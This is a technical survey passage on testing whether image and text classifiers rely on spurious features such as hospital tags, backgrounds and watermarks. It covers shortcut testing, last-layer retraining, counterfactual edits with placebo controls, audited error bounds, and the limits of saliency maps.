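Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure scores badly because every subject is singular or plural, so the validation probes were not trained on codes like the erased ones. For a hospital tag, this is an argument for switching the feature from present to absent instead of erasing it, because many real X-rays have no tag and their codes show what the changed code should look like. But the evidence comes from one language model and one grammar task, and the study did not include LEACE.

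### Varying the feature during training

In *shortcut testing*, Brown and colleagues train many versions of a model that encode the feature to different degrees, and check whether behaviour changes with the degree of encoding. This avoids editing an existing representation.

For chest X-rays, they added a second head that predicted the patient's age from the same encoder as the disease head. Multiplying the age head's training signal by a positive number made the encoder store more about age, and a negative number made it store less. They trained 125 models, using 25 multipliers with five random seeds each. They then froze each encoder and trained a new probe to measure how much age information the encoder contained.

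They measured the classifier's behaviour by its unfairness across ages. They fitted one logistic curve to how the true positive rate changed with age and another to how the false positive rate did, then averaged the absolute values of the two slopes. A slope of s corresponds to a change of about e^(10s) − 1 per decade of age, so a slope of 0.02 is a change of about 22%.

| Task and training data | Correlation of encoding with unfairness | p-value |
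|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Same task, 11-year age gap between classes | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Same task, ages balanced | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, race instead of age | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne in skin photos | 0.18 | 0.075 |

(A positive number means that models with more information about age or race were less fair.)

Brown and colleagues conclude that there was a shortcut in the first task but not in the acne task. But the two correlations are too close to support much of a contrast, as they fall just on either side of the usual significance threshold.

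Their clearest evidence that encoding age doesn't determine a model's behaviour comes from comparing models whose age probes were similarly accurate, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The performance of models trained on balanced data differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age, compared with 47% for those trained on data with the 11-year gap.

The method tests models that adapted to their codes during training, so no head receives an unfamiliar input. However, its results apply to a training procedure, not to the particular network a hospital has installed. It also shows only whether an effect is statistically detectable, not how large it is. Finally, it needs an intervention that changes the encoding. Using a negative multiplier is a form of adversarial training, which did not noticeably reduce reliance on the spurious feature in three of the four text datasets of Kumar and colleagues.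 Training a new probe for every model, as Brown and colleagues did, at least shows whether the encoding changed.

### One representation, two classifiers

Keeping the encoder fixed and changing only the head gives the most direct evidence that a representation can contain a feature the classifier doesn't use. In *deep feature reweighting*, Kirichenko and colleagues train a network normally, discard its last layer, and fit a new one by logistic regression on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes the weights on unhelpful features toward zero.

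| Dataset | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head | Average, original head | Average, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

A probe for the background or for gender would give the same result for both heads, because the code has not changed. The original code must also have contained good information about birds and hair, or the new head could not have used it.

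The representation can contain the core feature even if the original head does not use it. In the pictures of digits and garments described earlier, networks that relied on the digit alone had 0% worst-group accuracy, but a new linear layer could still recognise the garment with high accuracy. A new layer failed on a harder version with cars and trucks when the digit matched the label in every training image. The bird and hair networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned some of the core features before they were trained on the biased data.

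Retraining the last layer may reduce the dependence without ending it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) that retraining could improve worst-group accuracy on medical images but left the models susceptible to spurious correlations. That makes sense if some of the code's dimensions mix spurious and relevant features, since a linear layer can only change the weight on each dimension.

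### Training the head to ignore what it receives

SITAR, the method in *Shortcut Invariance*, leaves the shortcut in the code and trains the classifier not to respond to it. Its training noise is proportional to v_j, each dimension's correlation with the label:

z̄_j = z_j + α·v_j·e_j, with e_j ~ N(0, 1).

The loss for an image is then

L = L_VAE + CE(f(z̄), y) + λ‖f(z) − f(z̄)‖².

L_VAE is the β-VAE loss, and CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong label. The last term penalises the classifier if adding the noise changes its output. It is a squared version of the average change Δ, used here for training instead of testing.

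For a linear head with weights w_j, the last term averages λα²·Σ v_j²·w_j². The penalty on a weight for the colour dimension of the coloured digits (correlation 0.72) is therefore about 52 times the penalty on the same weight for a dimension with a correlation of 0.1. Adding equal noise to every dimension did not work, and neither did setting λ to zero.

When colour matched the label in every training image, an ordinary network scored 0% on a test set that mostly reversed the link, and SITAR scored 70.3%. When the training data contained only the majority groups, SITAR raised worst-group accuracy from 27.5% to 58.9% on CelebA hair colour, but only from 23.9% to 31.0% on Waterbirds.

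The noise has the same strength however widely a dimension's values are spread, so the encoder, which also learns from the labels, could reduce its effect by moving the codes for red and green further apart. The divergence term discourages this. Moving the means from ±1 to ±3 adds 8 to the loss at β = 2, but much less at a small β, which may be another reason why SITAR failed there.

*Shortcut Invariance* reports no probe of the trained code, so it doesn't directly show that the code still contains colour. The reconstruction loss makes this likely, because the decoder needs the colour to redraw the digit. If so, a colour probe would flag the classifier as a problem even though it hardly responds to colour.

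A small change can make the head use an ignored feature again. Samanta and colleagues trained 100 small autoencoders to stop reconstructing one of their inputs, while keeping the encoder fixed. The output for that input then detected its presence no better than chance (0.505, where guessing scores 0.5). Restoring only the constant added to that output raised the score to 0.815. Anyone who fine-tunes a network that ignores its hospital tag should therefore test it again afterwards.

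### When a probe fails to detect the feature

The head cannot depend on the tag if the code contains no information about it, but a probe can fail even when the information is there. Suppose the code contains two numbers, p and q, each +1 or −1 at random, and an image has a tag exactly when p and q are equal. No linear probe can exceed 75% accuracy on these four combinations, and one trained by logistic regression gets no useful signal. A head with one hidden layer, however, can compute the tag perfectly.

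Samanta and colleagues saw a milder version when they let the encoder change while training the output not to respond to the input. A linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.511, but more flexible predictors could still detect the input. A probe should therefore be at least as flexible as the head and take the same code as its input.

The probe also needs enough training and test data. With 100 test images, half of them tagged, a probe whose true accuracy is 58% will score at or below chance (50%) about 7% of the time. A classifier head trained on 100,000 images may have learned to use a signal that a probe trained on a few hundred can't detect.

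## How can the spurious feature be changed directly to test the classifier?

Probes and latent edits work only if someone can find the hospital tag in the network's code. Changing the tag in the X-ray itself needs no access to the code and closely matches the definition of dependence. The edit must change nothing else, which is easy for a tag in an empty corner, harder for a background, and close to impossible for a person's gender.

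### Adding or removing a tag

Adding a tag is easier than removing one, because removal leaves a hole to fill. Adebayo and colleagues used addition to confirm that their test networks really had learned a shortcut. In one task, networks estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, and the training images in the "pre-puberty" class carried a tag reading "MGH". In other versions, the shortcut was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They measured dependence with a *spurious score*:

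spurious score = P(f(x with the feature) = j | f(x) ≠ j).

Here x is an image without the feature, f(x) is the predicted class, and j is the class that the feature accompanied in training. If a network assigns 400 untagged X-rays to classes other than j, and adding the tag moves 360 of them to j, the score is 0.9. The group called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for any of the three features, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three features and every class.

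These thresholds suit an experiment that needs clear cases of both kinds. The ordinary network in the blue-patch experiment would count as spurious, since its accuracies imply a score of at least about 0.9. A network that scores 0.4 falls into neither category, but a hospital would still want to know about it.

The score also counts only label changes, so the toy classifier with weights (1, 0.5) would pass as "normal" even though it responds to the stamp.

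Adding a tag and removing one can give different results. Adding a tag to a healthy X-ray may be enough to make the classifier predict "pneumonia", while removing one from an X-ray with an obvious shadow on the lung may not change the prediction. It's worth trying both where possible.

### Swapping the background

To change a background, one needs a mask m that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The edited image is then

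x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·b,

where b is a new scene and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, applied such swaps to the Waterbirds test images and counted how often the prediction changed.

| Classifier | Worst-group accuracy | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 74.1% | 13.1% |
| Same network with last layer retrained on balanced groups | 92.2% | 8.4% |
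| Network trained on swapped backgrounds | 94.0% | 1.5% |

The last two classifiers have similar worst-group accuracy, but the swap changed over five times as many predictions for one as for the other. Most of that difference would not have shown up in error counts by group.

Alavi replaces each background with a randomly chosen land or water scene, so about half of the new backgrounds are the same type as the old one. The rates could be up to twice as high among swaps that change the type.

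Waterbirds is an unusually easy case because its images are already composites. A bird cut out of an ordinary photo keeps its original lighting and may have a visible edge, and a classifier could react to either.

### Comparing the edit with a placebo

A *placebo edit* performs the same operation as the real edit but leaves the suspected feature unchanged. Suppose 1,000 X-rays each have a tag from hospital A. Replacing each tag with one from hospital B changes 120 predictions (12%). Replacing each tag with a different one from hospital A, at the same size and in the same place, changes 20 (2%). The placebo edit shows the effect of pasting something into the image, so the best estimate of the effect of the hospital's identity is the difference, 10 percentage points.

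Because both edits use the same X-rays, the uncertainty depends on how the changes overlap. Say 15 X-rays changed under both edits, 105 only under the real one and 5 only under the placebo. The standard error of the difference is

√(105 + 5 − (105 − 5)²/1,000) / 1,000 = 0.01,

or 1 point, which gives a 95% interval of about 8 to 12 points.

The placebo has to be as drastic as the real edit, because any large edit tends to pull an extreme score back towards the average, whatever it changes. Alavi learned this from a method that proposes shortcuts by contrasting the images a classifier gets right most confidently with those it gets wrong or barely right. The method then edits both sets and measures the change in score rather than in prediction, since a prediction may stay the same when other spurious features outweigh the edited one. At first it compared each edit with a slight blur and a slight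 change in brightness, which were too mild to control for this effect.

As a result, the method wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, such as replacing one water scene with another. It also confirmed 9 of 28 edits on classifiers that had already learned to ignore the edited features. When Alavi used placebos of the same kind as the comparison, both counts fell to zero and every first-round finding still held. Alavi had not planned this correction and made it after the main results.

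### Editing with a generative model

An image generator can redraw a face to change its apparent gender, which a mask can't remove from a photo. This allows two tests of the classifier. One is to change the feature and see whether the prediction changes. The other is to request a small change to the image that alters the prediction, then see what the generator changed. An image produced the second way is called a *counterfactual explanation*.

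Delzer and Bender distinguish *true* from *false* counterfactuals. They trained a network to recognise smiles in photos with a watermark that was usually more opaque when the person smiled. To change the network's prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling", the generator sometimes changed the mouth so that the person really was smiling, which is a true counterfactual. In other cases it left the mouth alone and darkened the watermark. This is a false counterfactual, and it suggests that the network uses the watermark.

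The generator also has to keep the image realistic. Otherwise it may find an adversarial example, a faint, noise-like pattern that changes the prediction but doesn't show which recognisable features matter. The generator in this study, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, makes its changes through a diffusion model and uses a smoothed copy of the classifier to guide them. It also blocks repeats of earlier changes, so the next counterfactual for the same photo has to alter something else.

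The April 2026 study used these images to repair classifiers through counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). The generator made four counterfactuals per image, and a judge decided whether each one still belonged to its original class. The study added those that did to the training data with their original labels, then retrained the last layer. The table shows five of the nine cases. Average group accuracy is the mean accuracy over the four groups.

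| Task and spurious feature | Average group accuracy, before and after | Worst-group accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1% → 94.5% | 1.8% → 88.3% |
| Smiling; watermark | 51.3% → 79.6% | 7.3% → 51.2% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% → 79.1% | 38.2% → 52.1% |
| Cancer; hospital, both classes skewed | 55.3% → 78.7% | 9.2% → 45.9% |
| Cancer; hospital, one class skewed | 75.4% → 75.4% | 42.1% → 36.2% |

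CFKD had the best average group accuracy of the five methods in six of the nine cases. The gains suggest that the generator often changed the spurious feature without changing the core one. CFKD didn't help at all in the last row, and the accuracies alone don't show why.

There are two reasons to discount the ranking somewhat. A network trained on data with equal groups served as the judge in place of a human expert, so CFKD indirectly benefited from counterexamples that the other methods never had. Bender also helped create both CFKD and its generator.

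The share of false counterfactuals is a flawed measure of how much the classifier depends on the spurious feature, because it also reflects how easily the generator can make each change. Darkening a watermark, for example, is easier than adding a convincing shadow to a lung.

### What an editor changes by accident

A generator learns which features occur together in its own training images. When it edits a photo of a woman to look like a man, it may also shorten or darken the hair, so a change in the predicted hair colour would not show that the classifier depends on gender. In Alavi's experiments on CelebA, an automatic audit rejected the direct gender edit in one run, and the other two runs ended with no usable edits.

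Background edits more often failed to make the requested change than damaged the object. Alavi used a program to find the region to change and a diffusion model to repaint it. At most 0.3% of the edits damaged the object, but only 14–43% of the edits that passed an automatic check changed the type of background.

Failed edits dilute the result. Let s be the share of edits that succeed, r the overall rate of changed predictions, and g the placebo rate. If failed edits act like placebos, the rate among successful ones is

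(r − (1 − s)·g) / s.

With the earlier rates of 12% and 2%, and a success rate of 40%, that comes to 27%. So a low rate from generated edits is weak evidence that the classifier doesn't depend on the feature, unless someone has checked that the edits changed it.

### Giving partial reconstructions to another classifier

Partial reconstructions are another way to make edited images. A researcher can train a VAE on the hospital's X-rays, replace the part of the code that holds the tag, and give the decoded image to the classifier that the hospital uses. The earlier objection that a partial reconstruction describes only the model that made it doesn't apply here, because the VAE is used only to edit the image and the result is about the hospital's classifier.

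A VAE's reconstruction is blurrier than the original image, even when it is made from the complete code. The classifier learned from sharp images, so the blur alone may change its prediction. The diffusion decoders of Neukirch and colleagues are much sharper, but they still changed some predictions.

The right comparison is therefore with the full reconstruction, not the original. The following rates are invented:

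| Image given to the classifier | Share labelled "pneumonia" |
|---|---|
| Original tagged X-ray | 80% |
| Full reconstruction | 64% |
| Reconstruction with z1 replaced | 30% |
| Reconstruction with unrelated dimensions replaced | 60% |

The rate falls by 50 points between the first and third rows. Reconstruction alone accounts for 16 of those points, and replacing z1 accounts for the other 34. The placebo lowers the rate by 4 points, which leaves about 30 points for whatever z1 contains, and that may include more than the tag.

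Subtraction can't remove every effect of blur. Blur is more likely to erase a faint shadow on the lung than a large tag, so the classifier may rely on the tag more in reconstructions than in real X-rays. If the VAE omits a very small tag, replacing z1 has no tag to remove, so the test underestimates the classifier's reliance on it.

One way to keep the detail is to add only the difference between the two reconstructions to the original:

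x′ = x + (partial reconstruction − full reconstruction).

This leaves most of the photo sharp, but subtracting a blurred tag from a sharp one leaves a faint outline, which the classifier may still recognise.

### Text: counterexamples first, edits second

A short program can often check whether a feature is present in text, which is harder to do with images. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) applies this to MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled "entailment" if the second sentence follows from the first, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the first, and "neutral" otherwise. Words such as "never" are more common in contradictions, so a model may answer "contradiction" whenever such a word appears.

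Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model, GPT-4o, read examples without labels and propose shortcuts as small programs. They narrowed the 625 candidates to ten with statistical tests on the labels, then tested whether two trained classifiers, based on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, used these ten.

The first test was a quick screening on real counterexamples, which are pairs that have a feature associated with label k but a different correct label. A feature passed if the classifier wrongly answered k significantly more often on these pairs than on pairs without the feature. All ten features passed for both classifiers. But pairs with "never", for example, may differ from other pairs in other ways, so passing doesn't prove that the classifier depends on the feature.

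The second test rewrote the text. GPT-4o removed the feature from each chosen pair while trying to preserve the relation between the sentences. The small program checked that the feature was gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the relation. The effect on each pair was

Δp = p(k | edited pair) − p(k | original pair).

A feature counted as used if the average drop exceeded 3 percentage points and was significant at the 1% level. Nine of the ten features met this standard for BERT, and six did for RoBERTa. For example, one feature was the presence of "no" or "none" in the second sentence when the first contained a word like "there" or "is". Removing "no" or "none" from these pairs lowered BERT's probability by 6.8 points but had almost no effect on RoBERTa's. This feature had passed the screening for both models.

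Only one feature failed the test for both classifiers, and it had the strongest link with its label in the data. A pair has this feature when its first sentence contains "always", "all" or "every" and its second contains "never", "none" or "no". Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the models probably don't use it, but it would be fairer to call the result undecided. The test used only 27 distinct pairs and had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. The average drop was 7.4 points, more than for two of the features that passed for BERT.

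The successful results also need some caution. When a pair had several of the features, the edit removed them together, so the drop may not be due to one feature alone. Rewriting a sentence also changes other things about it. In film reviews, however, edits that removed words like "terrible" but kept the overall opinion lowered the probabilities by less than 1 point on average, which suggests that rewording by itself needn't have much effect.

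An edit also can't show that a feature is spurious. In a second task, detecting toxic comments, removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. *UNMASK* lists these insults among its spurious features, but they are surely part of what makes a comment toxic.

Finally, some edits changed the correct answer. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept their label, including 45 of the 50 sentence pairs. The failures were mostly slight shifts towards "neutral", for instance when "never" became "rarely". If 10% of the edits changed the answer, and a sound classifier lowered its probability by 80 points each time, the average would fall by 8 points, which is as large as several of the reported effects. The actual drop from changed answers was probably much smaller, because all five failures among the sentence pairs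 were borderline.

### When the validator accepts a bad edit

A *validator* is a program that approves edits, and a *false accept* is an edit it approves even though the core feature has changed. In one of Alavi's experiments, an editing network that had learned to change the classifier's prediction painted over the object itself. The validator, which used the image-and-caption model CLIP, still accepted 79–92% of those edits.

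Let δ be the share of accepted edits that are false accepts, Γ the rate at which valid edits change the prediction, and Γ_bad the same rate for false accepts. The rate among all accepted edits is

Γ_acc = (1 − δ)·Γ + δ·Γ_bad.

A good classifier should change its prediction when the core feature changes, so Γ_bad may be high. If Γ is 2%, Γ_bad is 90% and δ is 10%, then Γ_acc is 10.8%. A nearly sound classifier would then look much like the one in the placebo example.

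False accepts do a different kind of damage if the edited images go into training, because they keep their old labels and teach the network that the core feature is unreliable. Suppose the core feature agrees with the label in 98% of images and a watermark agrees in 90%. Edits randomise the background but not the watermark. With a false-accept rate of δ, the core feature's agreement falls to

0.98·(1 − δ) + 0.02·δ,

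which drops below 90% once δ exceeds 8.3%. In Alavi's simplified linear model, the classifier then follows the watermark whenever the two disagree.

Real networks can be even more fragile than the linear model predicts. Alavi made a version of Waterbirds with both a background and a watermark shortcut, and trained networks on images with random backgrounds. When a bird of the other class replaced the original in 5% of the images and the labels stayed the same, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The linear model had predicted that the networks would tolerate replacements in up to 10% of the images. Alavi later lowered this prediction to 3% by taking into account that only 21% of the images belonged to the smaller class.

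### The audited error bound

The remedy is to check a random sample of accepted edits by hand or by some other reliable means. Alavi uses this audit in an upper bound on a classifier's error on edited images. A valid edit doesn't change the correct label. The classifier can therefore be wrong on the edited image only if it was already wrong on the original or if the edit changed its prediction, so

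error on validly edited images ≤ error on ordinary images + Γ.

We can measure only Γ_acc, which includes false accepts. In the worst case for this bound, the false accepts never change a prediction and so hide some of the effect of valid edits. That gives Γ ≤ Γ_acc/(1 − δ). After allowing for sampling error, the bound becomes

error ≤ e + ε₁ + max over edit types of (g + ε₂)/(1 − δ̄).

Here e is the measured error on ordinary images, g is the measured rate at which one type of edit changes the prediction, and δ̄ is an upper confidence limit on δ from the audit. The margins ε₁ and ε₂ shrink as the samples grow.

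Suppose there is one type of edit, and we want 95% confidence. The classifier makes 3% errors on 2,000 ordinary images and changes its prediction on 4% of 2,000 accepted edits. Both margins are then 3.2 points. If an audit of 100 edits finds no false accepts, δ̄ is 4.0%, and the bound is

3% + 3.2% + (4% + 3.2%)/0.96 = 13.7%.

With five false accepts in the audit, δ̄ rises to about 12% and the bound to 14.4%. Most of the gap between the bound and the measured 3% + 4% comes from the sampling margins. In Alavi's tests on bird photos, the bound held in all 20 cases but was similarly loose. It was 7.8–8.9%, compared with measured errors of 1.6–1.8%.

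An upper bound can limit the possible harm but can't show that a classifier depends on the feature. The equation for Γ_acc also gives a lower bound, because Γ_bad can't exceed 100%:

Γ ≥ (Γ_acc − δ)/(1 − δ).

If 12% of accepted edits change the classifier's prediction and up to 10% of accepted edits could be false accepts, then as few as 2.2% of valid edits may change the prediction, which is hardly more than the placebo did.

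The upper bound covers only the kinds of change that the edits make. It doesn't cover a shortcut that nobody thought to edit, two edits applied to the same image, or a reversed correlation, such as a new dataset in which every waterbird is on land.

An edit that fails to change the background still counts as valid, because the correct label stays the same. An editor that usually does nothing would therefore produce a reassuringly low rate of changed predictions. The bound would be true, but only for images nearly the same as the originals.

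The validator also must not favour some images over others. Alavi gives an extreme example in which the validator accepts edits only for images that the classifier already misclassifies, and the edits never change the prediction. The classifier is then wrong on every accepted edit, while the bound stays close to the classifier's ordinary error rate.

Finally, the audit has to be correct. Alavi knew exactly what each edit had changed in the composite images, but only other models checked the validator's decisions on the generated edits. If those models make the same kinds of mistakes as the validator, they will miss the bad edits it accepted.

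## What does a saliency map measure?

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image and displays the scores as a heat map. It requires only the trained network and the image, whereas editing an image also requires knowing what to change and how to change it cleanly. Each saliency method computes a different quantity, which is generally not the effect of removing a feature from the image. A hospital tag that is bright on the heat map can therefore look like more direct evidence of a shortcut than it is.

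### Three formulas

The simplest map is the *input gradient*. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate the score S of a class near an image x₀ by a linear function:

S(x) ≈ w·x + b, with w = ∂S/∂x at x₀.

A pixel's brightness on the map is the absolute value of its entry in w or, for a colour image, the largest of the absolute values for its three colour channels. A tiny change to a bright pixel would therefore alter the score a lot. Because the values are absolute, the map doesn't show whether the score would rise or fall.

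*Integrated gradients* compares the image x with a *baseline* x′, a reference image that is usually black. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the gradient along the straight line between the two images and multiply it by the pixel's total change:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

The values for all pixels add up to S(x) − S(x′). This property is called *completeness*, and it lets people read each value as the pixel's share of the score.

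*Grad-CAM*, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced, works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. A convolutional network passes small filters over the whole image, and the feature map A_k is a grid that records how strongly filter k responded at each position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score y over each grid and uses the averages as weights:

a_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k,ij

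map = ReLU(Σ_k a_k·A_k).

Z is the number of cells in the grid, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The map is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells for two common networks of the time.

| Map | What a bright region means | What people often take it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | A tiny change here would alter the score a lot | The evidence for the class is here |
| Integrated gradients | This region gets a large share of the score difference between the image and the baseline | Removing this region would lower the score by that share |
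| Grad-CAM | Filters that on average raise the class score responded strongly here | The network based its decision on what is here |

### An example by hand

Suppose an X-ray classifier has only two inputs, the strength of a hospital tag, t, and the strength of a shadow on the lung, h. Its score for "pneumonia" is

S = min(t, 1) + 0.5h,

so the tag has no further effect once t reaches 1. An X-ray with t = 2 and h = 1 scores 1.5.

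Removing the tag would lower the score from 1.5 to 0.5, but the tag's input gradient is 0, which makes it look irrelevant. The shadow's gradient is 0.5. Integrated gradients handles this case correctly. On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the tag's gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying that average by the tag's total change of 2 gives 1. The shadow gets 0.5, and the two values add up to the score of 1.5. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-variable version of this example to argue against plain gradients.

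Now let the score be S = min(t, h), with t = 3 for the tag and h = 1 for the shadow. The shadow is smaller all along the line, so integrated gradients gives it the whole score of 1 and gives the tag 0, even though removing the tag would lower the score from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues also discuss a method from the economics of cost sharing that gives each input half. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, but the zero could lead someone testing for a shortcut to conclude wrongly that the score doesn't depend on the tag.

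In a simple Grad-CAM example, a hair-colour classifier has 2 × 2 feature maps. A filter for blue patches responds with 4 in the bottom right cell, and a filter for dark hair responds with 3 in the top left. Grad-CAM multiplies each response by the filter's averaged gradient for "blond", which is 0.5 for blue patches and −0.2 for dark hair. The bottom right cell gets 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the top left gets −0.2 × 3 = −0.6, which ReLU turns into 0. The map therefore shows the top left cell as black, the same as the empty cells, even though the dark hair there counted against "blond".

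A network can also use the absence of a tag, as Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* A correct map would then highlight the empty place where the tag could have been. Integrated gradients can't do this when the corner and the baseline are both black, because x_i − x′_i is zero there.

### Maps of the latent code

Selvaraju and colleagues note that y in Grad-CAM can be any differentiable activation in the network, not only a class score. Yang and colleagues used this to map the two parts of Chroma-VAE's code. For a photo with the blue patch, they computed one map from the gradients of the latent means μ1(x) and another from those of μ2(x). The μ1 map was brightest around the patch, while the μ2 map was spread over other parts of the photo, including some of the blond hair.

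These maps show which regions affect each part of the code. The calculation doesn't involve the classifier head, so a bright patch is evidence that z1 encodes the patch, not that the head uses it. The evidence that the head uses the patch came from moving the patch to the other class.

The μ2 map is weak evidence that z2 lacks the patch. Software usually rescales a heat map to its own maximum, so a faint response to the patch can disappear beside a strong response to the face. The z2 classifier's accuracy also fell somewhat when the patch moved.

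Grad-CAM's ReLU also causes a problem with latent dimensions because it keeps only positive contributions. For a class score, these are the ones that favour the class, but the sign of a latent dimension is arbitrary. A VAE that stores the patch as +1 and another that stores it as −1 can produce the same images and fit the prior equally well. Applying Grad-CAM to the sum of the latent means may therefore make the patch bright for one model and black for the other. Mapping each dimension separately without ReLU and then adding the absolute values would avoid this.

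Yang and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to compare three ordinary classifiers trained on the patched photos, with a hidden layer of 4, 32 or 128 units. The smaller the layer, the more the map concentrated on the patch. In the larger networks, the map also highlighted other regions of the photo. The group concludes that networks favour shortcuts especially when their capacity is limited.

The comparison is only suggestive. It shows one test photo, and each map is averaged over all training epochs (passes through the training data), so it reflects the course of training more than the finished classifier. Four numbers are enough to store both the patch and the hair colour, so the small layer didn't have to leave one out. The extra bright regions don't mean that the larger networks depended less on the patch. Moving the patch to the other class would test that for each layer size.

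### Where, but not what

A saliency map marks a location in an image, and one location can contain several features. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image-search results for each. The network did well on other images from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy in testing. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and they concluded that the network had learned a gender stereotype.

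That conclusion is probably right, but the maps alone don't establish it. A map that highlights the face could equally reflect reliance on age, expression or a surgical cap. The evidence for gender came from the network's errors and a count of the images. The network mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors, and 78% of the doctors in the images were men, while 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors without changing the number of images per class, the retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set.

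Some shortcuts have no location at all. Blur, tint and zoom affect the whole image, as does the colour difference between two hospitals' tissue slides. Zhou and colleagues score a map by the share of its total brightness that falls in the region F where they planted a feature:

share = Σ_{i in F} |s_i| / Σ_i |s_i|,

where s_i is the map's value at pixel i. If a tint covers the whole image, F is the whole image and every map scores 100%, including one made of random noise. The group therefore confined its planted blurs and colour shifts to part of each picture, which real scanners don't do.

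In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks on medical images with various penalties for relying on anything outside an expert-marked region. The penalties helped when the link between the diagnosis and the hospital or camera view changed after training. But the networks whose saliency maps best matched the expert's region were not reliably the ones that generalised best. The researchers had initially assumed that a network that generalises well would have maps that highlight the right anatomy. They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation "may not always be spatially defined".

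They also found a misleading bright spot in the simpler task of telling images with one cross from images with two. A small box in a bottom corner indicated the right answer in training and the wrong one in testing. One network was trained on images in which everything outside the crosses was scrambled, so it could not learn the box's position. It generalised well, yet its integrated-gradients maps still highlighted the box.

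### Does the map depend on the network?

The factor x_i − x′_i in integrated gradients may be part of the reason, because it copies the image's own brightness into the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two checks for maps that reflect the image more than the network:

- **Random weights.** Replace the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compare the new maps with the original.
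- **Random labels.** Train a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compare its maps with those of the properly trained network.

A saliency map that stays the same when the network's weights are randomized can't show what the network has learned. Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

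The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure. In the map for a photo of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When the ranking took signs into account, its correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

A linear network explains the pattern. If S = w·x and the baseline is black, then IG_i = w_i·x_i. With random weights, the map of a white digit on black is zero across the background and speckled over the digit. Someone who looks only at brightness sees a digit and may take it for a sensible explanation.

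Adebayo and colleagues also show why some maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained network. In a single layer with one random filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter responses are above zero. That pattern is constant in smooth areas and changes at edges. The letters in a hospital tag have sharp edges, so such a map could highlight the tag even if the network doesn't use it.

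The checks are easy to pass because they require only that the map change with the weights. Even random noise generated from the weights would pass. The 2025 paper *Disentangling Visual Transformers* overlooks this.

 

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* applies the random-weights check to a new kind of network and finds low similarity between the maps. This shows only that the maps depend on the weights, though the paper also takes it as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses.

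Zhou and colleagues tested saliency maps on networks that they knew depended on a particular feature. They randomly labelled photos of similar bird species, then added an artefact, such as a watermark, to the photos of one class, so that a network could score well only by using the artefact. Input gradients and Grad-CAM, which had passed the 2018 checks, did not consistently concentrate on the region containing the artefact.

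Failing the random-weights check doesn't always mean a saliency method is bad either. The check randomizes the weights starting at the output, so the early layers keep their trained filters for most of the test and still respond to the same shapes. Some similarity between the maps is therefore expected.

### What completeness can't guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients by its mathematical properties because they found no experiment that could distinguish a bad map from a badly behaved network. They proved that among methods that follow a single path from the baseline to the image, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms lead to the same method, but that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. These proofs do not establish that the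 values can be used to tell whether a classifier relies on a shortcut.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that feature attributions don't answer some questions about a model. Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and *linear*. A method is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, the value it gives each feature depends only on that feature's function. The theorem therefore covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that averages the effect of adding a feature to different sets of other features.

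The theorem asks whether such values reveal how the output responds when feature j moves by at most δ from its current value x_j. It makes two assumptions:

- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the range x_j ± δ. A black baseline meets this condition unless the pixel is already nearly black.
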